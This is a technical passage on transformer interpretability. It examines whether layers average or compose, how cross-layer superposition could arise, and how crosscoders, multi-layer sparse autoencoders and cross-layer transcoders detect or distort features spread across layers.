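For pure averaging, each layer should add the same update whether or not its neighbours are present. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far language models depart from this. For two successive layers with updates g₁ and g₂ and an input h, they calculated

g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h),

the change in the second layer's update caused by the first. For larger groups, they isolated the part that appears only when all the layers are present.

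In Pythia-410m, training raised the typical change for a pair from 0.35 to 0.62 times the size of the second layer's update. For groups of six neighbouring layers, the joint part rose from 0.02 to 0.98. All seven models in the study had increases for every group size from two to six. The strongest interactions in Pythia-410m were in the earlier middle layers, which broadly agrees with the dependence Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama.

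The result for six layers is less striking than it looks, for the same reason as the interactions measured in ResNet18. It is calculated by adding and subtracting 32 versions of the last layer's update. If those versions were unrelated and equal in size, the total would be about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one update. A trained layer may also respond erratically when several earlier layers are missing, because it never received such inputs in training.

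The result for pairs is easier to interpret. Subtracting the change leaves h + g₁(h) + g₂(h), the output the two layers would produce if they ran in parallel on the same input. If the layers were only averaging, this would make no difference. Kim and Lim found that it raised the model's prediction error more than adding a random vector of the same size did, and the same was true for larger groups in every model. This is a weak test, because many directions in the stream have little effect on the output. Even so, the layers in Pythia-410m, whose updates looked so even to Liu and colleagues, are not a pure ensemble.

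This dependence could come from either refinement or composition. Zhou and Bordelon's GPT-2 models with parallel layers suggest that much of it may be unnecessary. However, those models were trained with parallel layers from the start, while Kim and Lim changed models that had learned to use their layers in sequence.

### Groups of layers with different functions

Liu and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out other mechanisms that produce the same exponent and similar updates. They also allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which layers form functional groups. Each group has its own role and builds on the results of earlier groups, while the layers within a group average out one another's errors. A deeper model would then have larger groups rather than more groups.

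This arrangement would produce the same scaling law. Suppose n layers form G equal groups, and each group's error passes on unchanged to the output. A group has n/G layers, so its error has a variance of Gσ²/n. If the groups' errors are independent, the total variance is

G²σ²/n.

With 24 layers, a single group gives σ²/24 and four groups give 16σ²/24. In both cases, doubling the depth halves the loss if the number of groups stays the same. An exponent of 1 is therefore consistent with either one group or several. Functional groups would also explain why layers at the same relative depth match across models, and why vision transformers have phases within which one layer can replace another.

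To illustrate the idea, Liu and colleagues traced how Pythia-12B, a 36-layer model, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They first added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored the residual stream at one layer and one token to its value from the run without noise, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

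Restoring the stream at the words for the building brought back much of the probability in an earlier group of layers, and restoring it at "downtown" did the same in a later group. The researchers infer that the earlier group retrieves information about the Space Needle and the later group uses it to produce the name of the city. This is composition, because the later group depends on the earlier group's result. Published traces of three other models with 28 to 48 layers show a similar division, and each group appears to take up a roughly constant share of the depth.

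Within each group, the recovery varied from layer to layer without a clear trend. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that several layers store similar knowledge with different errors. The evidence is thin because it comes from one sentence and one sample of noise. They also tried five smaller Pythia models, but these gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without the noise.

The method also restores the entire residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have added. If layer 8 alone retrieved the fact, the skip connections would carry it forward, and restoring the stream at layer 9, 10 or 11 could recover the answer just as well. A single layer's retrieval could therefore also produce a wide band of layers where restoration succeeds. Restoring only one layer's update at a time would better test whether several layers retrieve the same fact.

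## The argument from shallow circuits to cross-layer superposition

Layers with the same role could each compute a feature in full, or they could compute it jointly. Researchers at Anthropic expect features in large models to be spread over layers and regard this as a serious obstacle to interpretability. One of their arguments, like the ensemble view, starts from the idea that a computation may need fewer steps than the network has layers.

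### Features smeared over layers

Templeton and colleagues extracted features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary trained to reconstruct each activation from only a few of its entries. They discuss cross-layer superposition as a limit of the method and believe it affects many features in large models. They argue that gradient descent often doesn't favor implementing a feature in any particular layer, or even within a single layer, so features can be "smeared" over several. For example, they ask whether it makes any difference in GPT-2 if a feature is in the 17th MLP or the 18th. They suspect the problem begins in fairly small models and grows with scale.

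They presented this as a belief and did not measure it, but it influenced where they looked for features. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a dictionary fitted after layer 20 might find a feature that layers 12 to 20 built together, but it would not properly capture one that layers 18 to 24 build, because layers 21 to 24 have not yet added their part. Transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict one MLP's output from its input, have more difficulty because each covers only a single layer's contribution.

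A circuit is a chain of features through which a network computes a result. Lindsey and colleagues explain how several layers could share one step of a circuit by redrawing the network. Two layers compute

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)),

which one can draw as two "almost parallel branches" from x to the output, with an extra connection that carries the first branch's result into the second. A circuit with one step could have half its neurons in each branch and work as if they were side by side. Lindsey and colleagues think this might be quite natural in a model with more layers than the circuit has steps. In a model with 100 layers, for example, a circuit with ten steps would leave an average of ten layers for each step.

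But one can redraw any two residual layers this way, even if the second is useless without the first. The layers are nearly parallel only if the extra connection has little effect. Kim and Lim's measurements suggest that the connection matters a good deal overall in Pythia-410m, but the argument requires only that it be irrelevant to a particular feature, which could still be true.

When making this argument, Templeton and colleagues cite only work on transcoders, and Lindsey and colleagues reason from the layout of the transformer. Neither group relies on the 2016 experiments with image classifiers, so their claim could be right even if Veit and colleagues were wrong about image classifiers.

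### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

An artificial example shows that cross-layer superposition is at least possible. It builds on a single-layer network described in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024). The network receives many inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at once. For every pair of inputs, it has to compute whether both are on, a task called universal AND.

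One neuron can compute the AND of two binary inputs a and b exactly, because ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 inputs, computing the AND of every pair this way would take 499,500 neurons, one per pair.

Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it responds whenever at least two inputs in its subset are on, but its response alone isn't enough to identify which ones. They check whether inputs 1 and 2 are both on by averaging the responses of all neurons whose subsets include both.

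Suppose there are 4,096 neurons, and each input has a 1/8 chance of belonging to each neuron's subset. A typical subset then has 125 inputs, and any two inputs share about 4,096 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 64 neurons. The table gives typical readings for the pair of inputs 1 and 2.

| Inputs that are on | Correct answer | Responses among the pair's 64 neurons | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | all respond with 1 | 1 |
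| 1 only | 0 | none respond | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 8 respond with 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 responds with 1 | 0.016 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 56 respond with 1, and 8 with 2 | 1.125 |

Some readings are slightly wrong because other inputs also affect the pair's neurons. This interference stays small only if few inputs are on. If input 1 and eight others are on but input 2 is off, the average reading is 1, the same as for a true AND. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies networks trained on this task, explains that sparse inputs let a network reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations.

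Hänni and colleagues proved that the error stays below ε if the number of neurons is about 1/ε² times a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. The number of pairs therefore grows much faster than the number of neurons as inputs are added. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons has to grow roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, which is still much slower than the growth in pairs.

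These guarantees are for very large networks. The proof uses the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, this is about five million, ten times the number of pairs. The example with 4,096 neurons gives good readings on typical inputs, but the proof does not cover it.

### Spreading the neurons over many layers

The neurons can be in different layers. In an online discussion of cross-layer superposition, one researcher suggested distributing them at random among the MLPs of a deep residual network. The residual stream has one subspace for the inputs and a separate one for the results. Every neuron reads only from the first and writes only to the second, so no neuron's output can affect another's input. Each neuron therefore computes exactly what it would in a single large MLP, and the stream contains the same results after the last layer.

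With 16 layers, each MLP has 256 of the 4,096 neurons. Suppose each neuron writes its response to its own dimension of the results subspace. The 64 neurons for a given pair are spread across the layers, about four in each. The 499,500 ANDs share 4,096 dimensions, so they are in superposition, and each AND depends on neurons in nearly every layer. The layers are also exactly parallel, because the extra connections in the redrawn network have no effect on the results.

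After layer 8, each AND would be only half built, so the final readout would give about 0.5 instead of 1 when both inputs are on. A dictionary fitted there would recover a direction whose cosine with the feature's final direction is about √(8/16), or 0.71. After the first layer, the cosine would be only 0.25. Separate dictionaries at each layer could therefore list the same AND under several directions.

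Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar problem with a smaller example. Two features are present at five successive layers, and two neighbouring MLPs combine them into a third, which is present at the last three of those layers. Training a separate dictionary for each layer would give 13 features, although the model has only three.

The activations halfway through the network may still be readable. A researcher who knew which neurons belonged to each pair could average the ones that had already responded. Suppose only inputs 1 and 2 are on, and every pair has four neurons in each layer. The table shows the expected number of false readings of at least 0.5 among the other 499,499 pairs.

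| Layers included | Neurons per pair | Expected false readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 871 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.0006 |

A single layer gives hundreds of false ANDs for one true AND, while eight layers give almost no false ones. If the neurons were assigned at random, some pairs would have fewer than four neurons in a layer, and false readings would be more common, especially with only one or two layers. Training a dictionary without this knowledge would also require finding the right directions, which is harder.

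Greater depth makes single layers less informative. If the same 4,096 neurons were spread over 100 layers, each pair would have an average of 0.64 neurons per layer, and about half the layers would have no neurons for a given pair.

### Whether training would find such a solution

A hand-designed network shows only what is possible. Hänni and colleagues offer some theoretical evidence that training could find a similar one. They proved that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights already represents every AND, so one can read the results from it before training.

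For each pair of inputs, the readout adds the responses of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign, and subtracts the responses of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If only one input is on, the two groups' responses are equal on average and cancel out. If both are on and the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the average response is about 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, so the difference is positive.

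Random neurons in different layers could provide the same readout if they all received the inputs. Training might then begin with weak traces of each AND throughout the network, with no obvious reason for it to concentrate them in one layer. However, a linear readout can recover a lot of information that a network never uses, and the proof does not show which traces training would strengthen.

Even in a small artificial network, a lower error than the number of neurons seems to allow is also not enough to establish computation in superposition. One network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions, because its error was lower than if it had represented only 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs and unintentionally changed the targets. The advantage disappeared when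 the mixing was removed.

The AND example also does not establish how much a network would gain by spreading features over layers. Its 16 narrower layers match a single layer with 4,096 neurons, but this does not show that spreading each AND over all 16 works better than assigning each AND to one of them.

### Why short paths do not imply superposition

Short paths show that layers depend only loosely on one another, but superposition also requires more features than neurons or dimensions. Three networks, each with 16 layers of 256 neurons, illustrate the difference. In all three, the neurons read from one subspace and write to another, as before.

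| Network | Features | Neurons per feature | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each feature | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Universal AND | 499,500 | about 64 | about 7,750 |

No computation in these networks goes through more than one branch, and shuffling the layers would change nothing. They would all look like ideal examples of the ensemble view's short paths, but only the last has superposition, and the first does not even spread its features over layers.

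Redundancy makes each feature more reliable but reduces capacity, while superposition represents more features but introduces interference between them. Shi and colleagues measure superposition as the number of features per dimension that a given type of readout can recover within an acceptable error. If each neuron counts as one dimension, the redundant network has 0.016 features per dimension and the AND network has about 122.

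Liu and colleagues concluded that the layers of language models average out one another's errors. This is evidence for redundancy, not superposition, because neurons in several layers can't represent other features if they all represent only the same one.

The two can occur together, however. The AND network uses 64 neurons for each pair, and averaging them keeps the interference under control. A researcher who examined only one pair could not distinguish this network from the redundant one by counting the pair's neurons or finding their layers. Unlike the neurons in the redundant network, those in the AND network also serve thousands of other pairs.

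### When a noisy copy becomes a part

If layers are averaging, each should have a noisy but complete copy of the feature, whereas if they are computing it jointly, no layer should be sufficient alone. For example, when two layers jointly compute abs(x), each layer alone gives the wrong answer for half of all inputs, however precisely it computes its part.

For features that depend on many neurons, the distinction can be a matter of degree. Suppose 64 neurons each give an estimate of whether an AND is 0 or 1. The estimates are correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all 64 gives an error of

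1/√64 = 0.125.

If the neurons are spread evenly over 16 layers, each layer has four of them, and a single layer's readout has an error of 1/√4 = 0.5. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and we count any reading above 0.5 as a 1. The joint readout is then wrong in about one in 30,000 cases, while a single layer's readout is wrong in 16% of cases.

Each layer's result could be called a noisy copy of the AND, because it is correct on average and better than chance, but one could also say that only the layers together compute the AND reliably. Which description fits depends on how much error is acceptable. Every layer has the feature if the error limit is 0.6, but seven layers are needed if the limit is 0.2.

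Each layer's error also depends on the number of layers. Spreading the same 64 neurons over four layers would give each layer an error of 0.25, and spreading them over 64 layers would give each layer one neuron and an error of 1. The joint error would be 0.125 in both cases. As a network gets deeper and its layers narrower, the layers gradually go from holding noisy copies to holding parts that are nearly useless alone.

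Even if redundancy and superposition produce the same average error, the sources of that error can differ. In the AND network, the errors come from other inputs. For example, when inputs 1 and 3 are on, the average reading for inputs 1 and 2 is 0.125 too high. In a purely redundant network, the errors need not depend on which other features are present, so checking for this dependence would help distinguish redundancy from superposition.

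### Tests that could separate the explanations

Skip connections carry earlier results forward, so finding the same feature in many layers of the residual stream is weak evidence about how those layers computed it. A better test is to examine what each layer adds. The table compares three possible explanations. In it, "different parts" refers to clear cases such as abs(x).

| Test | Later layers amplify an earlier result | Each layer computes a noisy copy | Layers compute different parts |
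|---|---|---|---|
| Read the feature from one layer's update | possible once the feature exists | correct on average, with random errors | wrong for particular inputs |
| Hide the earlier layers' results from a later layer | the later contribution disappears | little change | little change |
| Remove one layer's contribution but leave the others unchanged | the feature gets weaker | the feature gets weaker for all inputs | the feature fails for some inputs |
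| Compare two contributions when the feature's total strength is fixed | any errors tend to match | errors are mostly unrelated | one is large when the other is small |

For the removal test, researchers need to keep the later layers' inputs at their original values. Otherwise, removing a layer also changes what later layers compute, and the result mixes the two effects. They would then repeat the test while letting the later layers respond. If the feature weakens much more the second time, later layers were using the removed layer's output.

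If layers respond erratically to unfamiliar inputs, that could also look like dependence between layers. Kim and Lim's measurements may have this problem. Replacing a contribution with its value from a comparable input would be less disruptive than setting it to zero.

The readout test has a different weakness, which is that a readout trained with correct labels may combine information that the network never combines. Shi and colleagues therefore treat a successful readout as support for a relatively weak claim. For a strong claim, they require a change to the feature and a measured effect on behaviour. Here, researchers could alter the same feature's contributions in several layers and check whether the model's output changes with the sum of those contributions.

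Even then, researchers would have shown only that several layers compute the feature together. If two layers compute abs(x) using one neuron each, they use two neurons for one feature, which is not superposition. To establish cross-layer superposition, researchers would also need to show that the same group of neurons computes more features than it has neurons or dimensions. This is difficult in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features.

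### How chains of features limit spreading

The distributed AND network works because its inputs are available from the first layer and its results are not used until after the last. In a longer circuit, one step may depend on the result of another, so the two cannot freely use the same layers.

Suppose 16 layers build two results, a and b, in equal steps from 0 to 1. A second set of neurons, spread evenly over the same layers, computes a AND b as ReLU(a + b − 1). These neurons output 0 throughout the first half of the network, because a and b are each at most 0.5 there. Over all 16 layers, their combined output reaches only 22% of the correct value.

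If the first step instead uses layers 1 to 8 and the second uses layers 9 to 16, both can reach full strength. Each step is still spread over several layers, but only half as many. Training could allow some overlap by lowering the second step's threshold, but its neurons would then respond more often when only one of the two results was present.

A feature that many later steps use may therefore have to be complete early, while a feature that affects only the final prediction could form over more layers.

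The second half of Llama 3.1 70B is a promising place to look for cross-layer superposition, because Csordás and colleagues found that its 40 layers depend little on one another. But this independence would also allow each feature to remain within one layer.

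## What feature dictionaries have found across transformer layers

Researchers train a dictionary on a model's activations and examine its entries to find individual features, which measurements on whole layers cannot locate. A dictionary that covers several layers can have an entry for a feature that no single layer contains, but its results depend on how it matches activity across layers.

### How a crosscoder works

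A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which reads an activation vector and assigns each dictionary entry a strength, and a decoder, which multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues has one list of strengths for all the layers it covers, but a separate encoder and decoder for each layer. If aₗ is the activation vector at layer l, the strengths are

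f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b),

and the reconstruction of layer l is

âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ.

Training adjusts the matrices Eₗ and Dₗ and the constants b and cₗ. The crosscoder sums the layers' contributions before applying the ReLU, so weak signs of a feature in several layers can together activate its entry. An entry can have a different direction at each layer, so the crosscoder treats activity in two layers as the same feature if it occurs on the same inputs.

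Apart from an adjustable weight on the second term, training minimises

Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + Σₗ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dₗᵢ‖,

where dₗᵢ is the decoder direction of entry i at layer l. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries inactive. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the direction because training could otherwise evade it by halving the strengths and doubling the directions.

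Lindsey and colleagues could instead have joined an entry's directions at all layers into one long vector and penalised its length. The table compares the two options for an entry with strength 1.

| Length of the entry's direction | Sum of lengths | Length of the joined vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at one layer | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at one layer, 0.1 at another | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 at each of four layers | 4 | 2 |
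| 1 at each of 18 layers | 18 | 4.2 |

They chose the sum for two reasons. It makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders, since one entry active at four layers adds the same penalty as four entries active at one layer each. It also helps reveal features specific to particular layers. Removing the 0.1 in the second row lowers the penalty by 0.1 with the sum but only by 0.005 with the joined vector, so a penalty on the joined vector does little to remove it.

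This choice can determine what a crosscoder finds. Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment that compared two models instead of several layers. Summing the lengths encouraged entries that belonged to only one of the models, while using the joined vector produced none.

### Results from an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer transformer and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of entries, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. However, each crosscoder entry has weights for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 18,000 entries takes 18 times as much computation as training 18 autoencoders with 1,000 entries each. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

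The crosscoder also needed far fewer active entries to describe the whole model with a given error. This could be only because features persist across layers. In the earlier example, separate dictionaries list three features as 13, and a diagram of causes and effects would have 14 arrows. Ten of them would show only that a feature persists from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would need two arrows, from the two original features to the one that the MLPs build from them.

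To see where features are strongest, Lindsey and colleagues examined the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen dictionary entries across layers. Most peaked at one layer and declined on both sides, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many had substantial lengths at most or all layers. Lindsey and colleagues caution that amplification could also make a feature grow gradually.

The directions also drifted considerably from layer to layer, even across layers where the entry remained strong, though they were much more stable than expected by chance. Lindsey and colleagues infer that skip connections do not simply carry these features forward unchanged. Later layers must be adding something, though not necessarily a missing part of the feature.

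Another of their experiments suggests one cause of the drift. They trained a crosscoder that reads the residual stream before a single MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present only in its output, and those present in both. Features present in both had only weakly related directions before and after the MLP. MLPs therefore seem to pass on many features in new directions without otherwise changing them, which would make a feature drift even if a single layer had computed it completely.

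The features in the third group appear to be new at this MLP. One of them responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest input features each responded to one such word in particular contexts. A single MLP seems to compute this feature from simpler ones. If features in cross-layer superposition exist, they are more likely to be in the middle group, because an earlier layer would already have built part of them. But that group also includes amplified features, and the experiment did not separate the two kinds.

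The researchers also tried limiting each entry to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly evenly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so features seem to have no typical span. If most features spanned three layers, for example, widening the window from one layer to three should have brought most of the benefit.

In another version, each entry read only one layer but reconstructed that layer and all later ones. This version needed three to four times as many entries as the full crosscoder to perform equally well. Features that several layers build together could cause this gap, because they would be hard to recognise from the first of those layers. But reading more layers could also help by averaging out noise, even for features that a single layer builds.

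Other researchers link the entries of separate dictionaries after training. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) matches entries in successive layers by the similarity of their directions to trace where a feature first appears and how it changes. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) found that many features passed from one layer to the next. Others resembled logical combinations of features in the previous layer, as the composition view predicts.

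### A single dictionary for every layer

A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength across all layers, so it cannot show at which layers the feature is active for a particular word. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided this limitation by training one autoencoder on the residual stream at all layers, treating each layer's activation vector as a separate example. Each feature has the same direction at every layer, and only the 32 strongest features are active in each vector.

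Over 10 million tokens, most dictionary entries were active at several layers. For a single token, however, an entry was usually active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The researchers had expected entries to switch on at some layer and stay active, as persistent features do.

Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance of the layer numbers at which each dictionary entry was active. Suppose an entry is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another. Its variance is zero within each token but 9 across the two. In models of the Pythia family, a typical entry's variance over all tokens was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all entries combined. The variance within a single token was only about 1% to 10% of that entry's variance over all tokens.

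These percentages are consistent with features that last several layers. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over depth, the total variance is about 48. If we take 70% and 5% from the two ranges, the average variance within one token is 0.7 × 0.05 × 48, or about 1.7. An entry equally active at four successive layers has a variance of 1.25, and one equally active at five has a variance of 2. The average could also come from a majority of entries active at one layer and a minority active at many.

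An entry can also switch off while its feature remains in the stream. If the feature's direction drifts, a different entry may activate instead, whereas a crosscoder would count both as one feature. The entry may also drop out of the top 32 if later layers write other features more strongly. Lawson and colleagues themselves consider drift a significant obstacle to this kind of analysis.

They tried to correct for drift by first applying a trained transformation to each layer to make its activations more like those of the final layer. As expected, entries were then active at somewhat more layers for a given token. But their variance over all tokens fell to between 37% and 41% of the total, so the correction did not generally increase activity across layers. Without the correction, larger models had more similar activations at neighbouring layers and more entries active at several layers.

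Layers may compute a feature jointly even if each dictionary entry is active only briefly. In the network that spreads its ANDs over 16 layers, each AND's direction changes as more layers contribute. A dictionary with one fixed direction per entry could split such a feature among several entries, each active for only a few layers. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that joining all layers' activations into one vector might be better for finding cross-layer superposition. They tried that first but abandoned it, partly because they could not use it to follow an entry's activity from layer to layer.

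Using a fixed direction can therefore make one drifting feature look like several that each last only a few layers, while a crosscoder can make a feature seem to span more layers than it does, as Demou and colleagues found.

### Cross-layer transcoders and circuit tracing

Crosscoders and autoencoders reconstruct what is in the stream, but not how the model computed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLPs. Each entry reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If xₖ is the stream at layer k, the strengths of that layer's entries are

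fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ),

where JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖₗfₖ,

so entries from every layer up to l can contribute to it.

Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. The largest version for an 18-layer transformer had 10 million entries and matched the original model's top next-token prediction about half the time. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

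To study one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly one entry contributes to another or to the output. The table compares graphs from the cross-layer transcoder with graphs from a set of single-layer transcoders that also has 10 million entries in total.

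| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Path length here is the number of steps in the graph from the input tokens to the output, and is unrelated to the number of residual branches in the image classifier experiments. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the input tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit and measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from dictionary entries rather than reconstruction errors.

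The cross-layer transcoder may have a higher replacement score mainly because its paths have fewer steps, rather than because it explains each step better. If each step accounts for 80% of its input, a path of 2.3 steps accounts for 0.8²·³, or 60%. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps accounts for 40%. Both results are close to the published scores, but the calculation is rough because path lengths vary within a graph and the published figures may not describe the same prompts.

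Cross-layer transcoders often shorten paths by collapsing chains that repeatedly amplify a feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the correct answer is "Denmark", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues think such chains arise partly because the residual stream grows with depth, so a model has to keep strengthening a feature to prevent newer ones from drowning it out.

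They also found a problem with this simplification. In the separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforced one another over later layers. The cross-layer graph leaves out this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder gets the right answer by a different mechanism than the model does.

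### When a transcoder removes a step

A study published on an online forum in 2026 showed that this can happen even when reconstruction is perfect. It used a small network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The network computes in two steps whether both a differs from b and c differs from d.

1. The first MLP has four neurons. ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1) detect a difference in the first pair, and two similar neurons detect a difference in the second.
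2. The second MLP has one neuron, which adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

With enough pressure to keep entries inactive, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both MLPs perfectly without using any second-layer entries. Eight first-layer entries acted as a lookup table. Four responded to the four inputs whose answer is yes, and the other four responded to cases where one of the pairs matched. These entries wrote the second MLP's result directly, without using the differences the first MLP had computed. Separate transcoders recovered the real second step.

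The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues penalise the length of the joined vector, whereas Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of lengths for crosscoders. Ameisen and colleagues also pass the length through tanh, a function that levels off at 1. Suppose an active entry that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(2), or 0.96. Two such entries have a total penalty of 1.93, but one entry that writes equally to both layers has a penalty of only tanh(2√2), or 0.99.

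The forum study suggests summing the lengths as a remedy. One reader had tried this in transcoders for the Qwen 3 language model and seen little difference in how active entries were distributed over layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, because with summed lengths the penalty on the shared entry would be tanh(4), which is still below 1.

The shortcut might not be practical for larger problems. With ten pairs instead of two, the two-step design needs 21 neurons, while a lookup table needs 1,024 entries just to recognise the inputs whose answer is yes. Large models may have too many possible inputs for such tables, according to the forum study. But the penalty depends on how many entries are active, and only one of the 1,024 would be active at a time, so a large enough dictionary could still learn the table instead of the two-step design.

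Even without this bias, accurate reconstruction would not show how many steps a model uses. Suppose we replace the second MLP's neuron with four neurons that each detect one of the four correct inputs directly, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). The new network reaches its answer in one step, but its residual stream and MLP outputs are identical to the original's on all 16 inputs. Any transcoder would therefore receive the same training data from both networks and could not describe both correctly.

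We can distinguish the original network from the altered one by blocking the first MLP's output from reaching the second. The original then always outputs 0, while the altered network still gives the right answer. So when a method that favours shallow graphs produces one, that graph is a hypothesis about the model and should be tested with an intervention like this.

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by intervening in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one entry on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first entry. But they point out that their procedure nearly guarantees agreement for direct effects, so only effects that pass through intermediate entries really test the graphs. The test is therefore especially weak for determining whether a direct connection has replaced a longer chain.

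In a comparison of how disturbances spread through the original and replacement models, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers. Separate transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so they were not clearly more faithful overall. They can also make a circuit look too deep by representing each stage of an amplification as a separate step.

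### Signs of missing steps in language models

The forum study also included tests for this effect in language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active entries at the first layer as at later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the contributions came about equally from all depths.

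We would expect this if cross-layer transcoders removed intermediate steps, but also if they worked as intended, because they should assign a persistent or amplified feature to the layer where it first appears.

Examining one prompt more closely gives better evidence. Gemma completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a common software licence with "sell". The separate transcoders had features in late layers for lists of present-tense verbs. These features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

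The researchers could not find a counterpart in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model had memorised the text. The interventions make a general verb feature plausible, but the researchers say they do not know the model's real circuit and so cannot be sure which graph is closer to it.

Some evidence suggests that the connections in cross-layer graphs carry information about the model. Shi and colleagues describe a preliminary test from May 2026 in which a language model had to pick the entry that would change another model's behaviour from groups of similar entries. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.46 when given only the texts that activated each entry most, and 0.38 when also given each entry's connections to later entries. Shi and colleagues found no separate audit of the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders comparable to the audits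 of sparse autoencoders.

### Tests that do not depend on activation dictionaries

Kim and Lim avoid having to choose a dictionary by measuring how much one layer changes the next layer's update. In the two-step Boolean network, removing the first MLP changes the second's output from 1 to 0 whenever the answer is yes, so their measure is 1. It is 0 in the one-step version. In the seven language models they studied, the typical value for neighbouring layers at the end of training was between 0.52 and 0.80. The measure can exceed 1, so it is not a fraction of the update, but values this large suggest that a graph with few steps may omit real dependence.

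However, the same measure cannot detect the clearest kind of joint computation, in which two layers each compute half of a function such as abs(x). Neither layer affects the other, so the measure is 0. Kim and Lim also found that layers with more similar activations tended to interact less. Features shared by many layers could be common among those layers, but their method would not reveal them.

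Another approach, parameter decomposition, tries to divide a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components so that only a few matter on any one input. A component can include weights from several layers, so it could directly describe a computation those layers perform together. Shi and colleagues report that an early version recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including some with representations spread over layers.

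*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied a later version of the method to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. According to Shi and colleagues, the method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. It requires that pieces marked as unimportant for an input can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This is stricter than testing only the removal of all of them at once, which pieces that cancel one another would pass.

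The number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times that of the main decomposition. But in transcoders for the same model, the number in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so computations in this model cross the boundaries between heads.

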